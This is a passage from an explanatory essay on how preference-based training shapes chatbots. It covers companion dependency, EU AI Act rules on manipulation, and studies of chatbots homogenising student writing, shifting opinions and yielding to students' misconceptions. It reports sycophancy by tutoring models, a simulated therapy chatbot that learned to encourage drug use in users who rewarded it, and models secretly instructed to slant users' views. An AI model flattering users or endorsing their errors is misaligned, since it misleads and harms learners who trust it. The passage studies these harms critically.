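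Preference labels are poorly suited to detecting this kind of harm because annotators usually judge one reply at a time. Dependence would develop over weeks or months, and each reply along the way might deserve its good rating. To test Lodoen and Orchard's worry about human relationships, researchers would have to follow users of companion apps for a long time and compare them with similar non-users. Companions could also do some good. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that loneliness is widespread among children and adolescents in Europe, and that AI companions could ease or worsen it.

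Roeingh discusses the KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026. It would require providers of AI companions that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The proposal also covers general chatbots, so it could apply to products not designed as companions. Roeingh asks how to distinguish engagement from dependency, and how a provider could test for a harm that may appear only with time. A company that tested its chatbot only by asking people which reply they preferred could not answer either question.

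### What disclosure can and cannot do

Telling people that they are talking to an AI keeps them from mistaking it for a person, which matters if they are about to confide in it. But it seems to do little to make the AI less persuasive. Lodoen and Orchard cite a study by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling content as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues on the stated source of advice also suggests this. The label probably has little effect because it is irrelevant to whether a particular claim is justified. The car owner already knew that software wrote the reply, but that didn't help them judge whether it should have said "definitely".

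Information inside the answer has more effect. Lodoen and Orchard also cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people agreed with an AI system less often when it expressed uncertainty. If the chatbot had said that the decision was close and depended on the condition of the rest of the car, the user would have known what to find out next. Expressing uncertainty helps only if the uncertainty is real, because hedging every answer would also make people doubt the correct ones. But annotators tend to rate hedged answers lower, so ordinary preference learning may remove the kind of disclosure that works best.

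A chatbot that leaves out doubts for the user's own good could lose users' trust, even when it is probably right. McKenna considers a similar proposal for scientists, that they may omit complications if this gets the public to accept well-established findings. One of McKenna's objections is that people who suspect scientists of hiding something become less willing to believe them, even when the findings are sound.

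Companies could also publish who their annotators are, what instructions they receive and how well the chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy. Few users would read this, but outsiders could use it to check whether a company had looked for the problem, which they need to know to apply the indifference account.

### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation by AI since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

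- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
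- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The words "or the effect" mean that the ban can cover unplanned influence. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it can apply without any intention to manipulate, unless the effect is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent it. But the word "purposefully" suggests that some purpose is required. Under the guidelines, it covers techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that "objectively aim" to do so. It is unclear whether a tone that a model picked up from annotators meets that description. The guidelines can't settle this, because they are non-binding and, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on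 prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

The car reply would fall outside the ban in any case, because selling an old car that was perhaps worth repairing is hardly a significant harm. Most sympathetic or overconfident replies would too. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban doesn't cover emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate, or misleading output from a model's hallucinations if the provider has warned users about them. The law firm Arthur Cox reports in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that the guidelines count companions designed to be engaging among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm, as long as they don't use manipulative or deceptive practices. The Commission also wants the bans read narrowly, because breaking them carries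 the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A stronger case would be the therapy chatbot simulated by Williams and colleagues, which learned to encourage drug use in the users who rewarded it. If a real company saw this in testing and released the chatbot anyway, the harm would be serious and the company could hardly call it incidental. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

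Preference learning is most likely to produce an influence that falls between these two cases, a slight push on a very large number of people. The guidelines list scale and cumulative effects among the factors for assessing harm. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the effect on each individual must still be material and significant, so a million slightly worse decisions would not together amount to a breach.

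National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The Commission's own powers over the makers of AI models began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the duty to make clear to consumers that a chatbot is an AI also took effect on 2 August, and that the Commission lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks of AI. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the first test of the rules, which concerns incidents at AI laboratories, not how chatbots talk to users.

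## What does it mean for teachers and students?

A student who asks a chatbot to tidy up an essay may hand in something that no longer sounds like them. Lodoen and Orchard worry that students will unknowingly adopt voices and perspectives "very different from their own", and eventually lose the ability to put ideas into their own words. They also worry that students will assume the chatbot's English is the correct kind. In tutoring, the main worry is sycophancy, because a chatbot that agrees with a student's mistake leaves the student believing it.

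Researchers have tested parts of each worry, but none of the experiments below isolates preference learning as the cause, because they used either finished chatbots or models instructed to be biased or agreeable. The results show how a chatbot's habits can affect its users, wherever those habits came from.

### Voice

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indian and 58 American adults to write short pieces in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

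Suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The researchers also trained a simple program to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy on emails fell from 83% without suggestions to 60% with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, so the suggestions removed most of what distinguished the two groups. They reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, so grammar correction doesn't explain the change.

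The Indian writers moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than the Americans moved towards theirs. This may be partly because the Indians accepted more of the suggestions, which supplied about 53% of their text, compared with 42% for the Americans. What they wrote about also changed. Indians who wrote about Diwali unaided mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

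Editing can change a text as much as autocompletion does. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) compares how students and chatbots revised the same 86 essays about self-driving cars. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after an expert commented on each draft. Three chatbots were then given the same drafts and comments. The students made small changes that went in different directions, while the chatbots made large changes that all moved the essays in the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the chatbots removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns, and with them much of the first-person voice.

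One student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the student would have handed in an argument that contradicted itself.

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 American adults write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Those who let it write much of the essay found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people without access found theirs. But they were just as satisfied, so a satisfaction rating would not have shown the loss. People who had access but used the chatbot only for information or advice, or not at all, gave answers much like those of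 people without access. However, participants chose how much to use it, and those who cared most about their own voice may have used it least.

The experiments measured what people wrote, not what they thought good English was, so they don't show that students come to regard one register of English as correct. A student could accept a formal phrase for an email and still value other ways of speaking. Nor is every move towards a common style a loss. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that students' reports have become more like chatbot prose, but also more like the writing of expert statisticians, which statistics teachers presumably want. But teachers often set such reports so that students discover what they have misunderstood, and a report that a chatbot has polished has little value for that purpose.

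### Opinions

The first large experiment on how language models affect users' opinions used GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions from a model with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. They were about twice as likely to argue the model's side as people who wrote alone.

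In a survey after the writing, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few had noticed the slant, and even among people whose views the assistant's suggestions contradicted, only 30% said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the idea again in 2026 with more than 2,500 people, on topics such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Participants moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who accepted none of the suggestions moved too, so the effect doesn't depend on copying the assistant's words. A disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

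*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. A suggestion that appears while someone is still deciding what they think draws their attention to one way of framing the issue. They then develop that framing with their own experiences and in their own tone, and by the end it feels like their own idea. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, but its explanation fits the finding about people who accepted no suggestions.

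Social stereotypes can pass into students' work in the same way. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues had 123 undergraduates read a biography of an imaginary graduate and write a career plan for that person. The biographies were identical except for a male or female name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, and the others had to consult a Llama model at least three times. The researchers measured the share of sentences that described the graduate as independent, ambitious or successful.

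| Who helped | Share of such sentences, men minus women |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 percentage points |
| Llama, told to avoid stereotypes | 3.2 |
| Llama, told to follow stereotypes | 24.2 |

When the biased model wrote the plans by itself, the gap was 34.3 points, so students took on only part of its bias. Nearly all of the effect came from weaker descriptions of women. Students who wrote alone also showed a gap, and the model told to avoid stereotypes may have helped reduce it. A school therefore has some influence over the gap through the instructions it gives its writing assistant.

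In these experiments on opinions and stereotypes, the researchers deliberately chose a strong bias. An ordinary chatbot's leanings are weaker and vary by topic, so its effect on one essay is probably smaller. It may instead encourage students not to take a side. In the essays on money and happiness, the share that stayed neutral was 69% higher among heavy users of GPT-4o mini than among people who wrote alone. But people without a firm opinion may also have been more willing to let the chatbot write.

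One precaution is to write down a position before opening the assistant. Mor Naaman, a co-author of the 2026 study, told Science News that he does this so he knows the seed of the idea is his. Most participants in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) also began on their own and turned to the chatbot towards the end. Essays took longer with unlimited access to a chatbot (30.4 minutes on average) than without one (22.5 minutes). The essay-writing study did not test whether starting alone protects a student's opinion.

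### Does the tutor correct the student?

Chatbots are more likely to answer a question correctly if the student has suggested the right answer, and much less likely if the student has suggested a wrong one. *Check My Work?* (2025) reports this for five models across a range of school and university subjects. Most of the effect came from models switching to the student's answer, so chatbots are least likely to correct the students who most need it.

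In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested what happens when a student resists a correction. They collected 360 common misconceptions in six subjects, from mathematics to economics. A simulated student stated a misconception, the chatbot replied, and the student then pressed it to agree. The table shows the percentage of second replies that endorsed or blurred the misconception, based on 4,529 replies from two late-2025 models.

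| How the student pressed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced terms that don't apply at this level | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Said that their notes or teacher agreed with them | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked not to be told they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Claude and GPT-5.2 both gave way about 14% of the time overall, but to different kinds of pressure. Claude was more likely than GPT-5.2 to give way when a student brought up relativity to defend a mistake about everyday motion, while GPT-5.2 was more likely to do so when a student pleaded for reassurance.

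These rates depend heavily on who was judging. GPT-5.2 and Claude each labeled all the replies, and the two researchers decided the 530 cases where the models' labels differed, judging 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 98 cases where the labels matched, and changed 10 from acceptable to sycophantic. If the same proportion of all the matching cases needed that change, the overall rate would be about 23%, though a sample of 98 is small. But the researchers were arguing that sycophancy is a danger in education, and other teachers might have accepted some of the gentler replies.

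Some softening of corrections is good teaching, since harshness can make a student give up, and a tutor should usually follow the teacher's notation. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this and count a reply as a failure only if it leaves the misconception uncorrected. Their aim is a tutor that is "kind-but-correct". In a related test from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a student says that a teaching assistant found something wrong with their results but doesn't say what. A good tutor would ask what it was, whereas a sycophantic one might invent a fault.

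Simulated students can't show whether such replies harm learning. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to fix a faulty program with one chatbot, then fixed a different program with another. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but the researchers had instructed one to agree with students' mistaken ideas. For example, if a student thought a model was too simple for its data when it was really too complex, the agreeing chatbot would help them make it even more complex.

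Students improved their programs by an average of 49.3% with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeing one, where 0% is the faulty program and 100% is a full repair. Results varied widely between students, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The agreeing chatbot also left students with more misplaced confidence in their beliefs about the program, though they did not have significantly fewer correct beliefs.

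The gap between two chatbots on the market may be smaller. In the study, a separate model with the solutions identified the student's wrong ideas for both chatbots, and ordinary chatbots don't have this help. The study covered one short session and didn't measure what students remembered later.

### The answer students like and the answer that teaches

The students in Bo and colleagues' study rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them. If a company had trained a chatbot on these ratings, the training would have done almost nothing to favor the behavior of the chatbot that helped ten times as much.

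Annotators could rate a full explanation above a hint that would teach a student more. Suppose a student writes that (a + b)² equals a² + b². One reply gives the correct expansion, a² + 2ab + b², and explains each term. Another asks the student to put 1 in place of both letters and compare the two sides. The student gets 4 on one side and 2 on the other, sees that the rule fails, and has a method for checking the next rule. But an annotator who already knows algebra learns nothing from the hint and may find the full explanation more helpful. In one large preference dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, annotators usually rejected short, minimal answers. If annotators treated hints the same way, training could make hints rare.

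The full explanation is sometimes the better choice. A student who has never seen the expansion may need an example first, while one checking homework may only want to know whether the answer is right. But annotators label a reply by how it looks at the time, before anyone knows what the student will learn from it.

Developers could instead have students try a new problem without help after seeing a reply, and reward whichever kind of reply led to more correct solutions. This takes far more work than asking for a preference. If 60% of students solved the next problem after a hint and 50% after an explanation, a researcher would need nearly 400 students for each reply to detect the difference reliably. Pooling results over many problems would help. The choice of test would also matter, since routine exercises could reward drilling over understanding.

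### Labels from teachers

Teachers could judge the replies in place of crowd workers or students. They know which mistakes are common and when a hint is likely to work, so their preferences should be better evidence about teaching. Some developers already train models for education. Kasneci and Kasneci cite LearnLM, which adapts Google's Gemini models for learning, and a 2025 project that used reinforcement learning to shift models from solving problems to teaching students to solve them. They take these as evidence that the training signal affects how a model teaches, but warn that training a model for good pedagogy doesn't guarantee that it will stand by a correction under pressure. They tested only general-purpose models, so it remains unclear whether specialised ones do better.

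Teachers' labels would also have shared biases. A mild preference for guiding questions could produce a chatbot that asks them even when a student just needs a definition. Teachers in one country may favour a method of long division that pupils elsewhere have never seen. Teachers may also reward praise for effort, or formal English, because their profession values these things. A teacher reading a transcript can see that a reply resembles good teaching without seeing whether the student learned from it.

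AI judges would be a poor substitute for now. When GPT-5.2 marked its own tutoring in Kasneci and Kasneci's test, it passed all 322 replies that were counted as sycophantic in the final marking. It also missed most of Claude's failures, so it wasn't lenient only towards itself. Training a tutor on its judgments would have done little to stop the tutor from giving way to students.

### A classroom exercise

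Students can see how this happens by acting as annotators. The teacher asks why summer is hotter than winter and hands out two replies. Reply A praises the question, then says that summer is definitely hotter because the Earth is closer to the Sun. Reply B says, without any warmth, that the cause is probably the tilt of the Earth's axis. Before looking anything up, each student chooses the better reply and writes down what swayed them, such as the friendly tone, the certainty or something they remembered from a lesson.

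A second class gets the same two explanations with the styles swapped, so the tilt explanation now comes with praise and certainty, and the distance explanation comes with a plain "probably". If 12 of 30 students choose the tilt explanation in the first class and 24 of 30 in the second, the difference probably comes from the style, because the explanations were the same. The classes may also differ in what they already knew.

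Older students can use the Bradley-Terry model to work out how much each factor counted. In the first class, the log-odds of choosing the tilt are ln(12/18), or −0.41, which is the effect of the content minus the effect of the style. In the second, they are ln(24/6), or 1.39, which is the sum of the two effects. Solving for each gives 0.49 for content and 0.90 for style, so style mattered almost twice as much as being right in this invented example.

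Then the students check the facts in an almanac. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, at about 147 million kilometres, and farthest in early July, at about 152 million. January is winter in Europe and summer in Australia, so distance can't be the cause of the seasons. The students return to the reasons they wrote down and mark which ones had anything to do with whether the answer was true.

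The teacher can finish by discarding the students' reasons and keeping only their choices, which are all that ordinary labels would record. In the first class, 60% chose the confident wrong answer, and a chatbot trained on that split could learn to give such answers nearly every time.

The exercise seems untested, so it is unclear whether it would make students harder to mislead. Lodoen and Orchard recommend teaching AI literacy and training students to use chatbots in each discipline, but they don't test either. The disclaimer in the 2026 opinion study failed, so a general warning evidently isn't enough. Practice at noticing what swayed a particular choice might help more.

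Researchers could test whether the exercise helps students tell good answers from bad ones by teaching it to half of a group and, some weeks later, having everyone solve problems with a chatbot that sometimes agrees with their mistakes. The chatbot should also give some correct answers in a warm, confident tone, because students who had merely learned to distrust that tone would reject those too.
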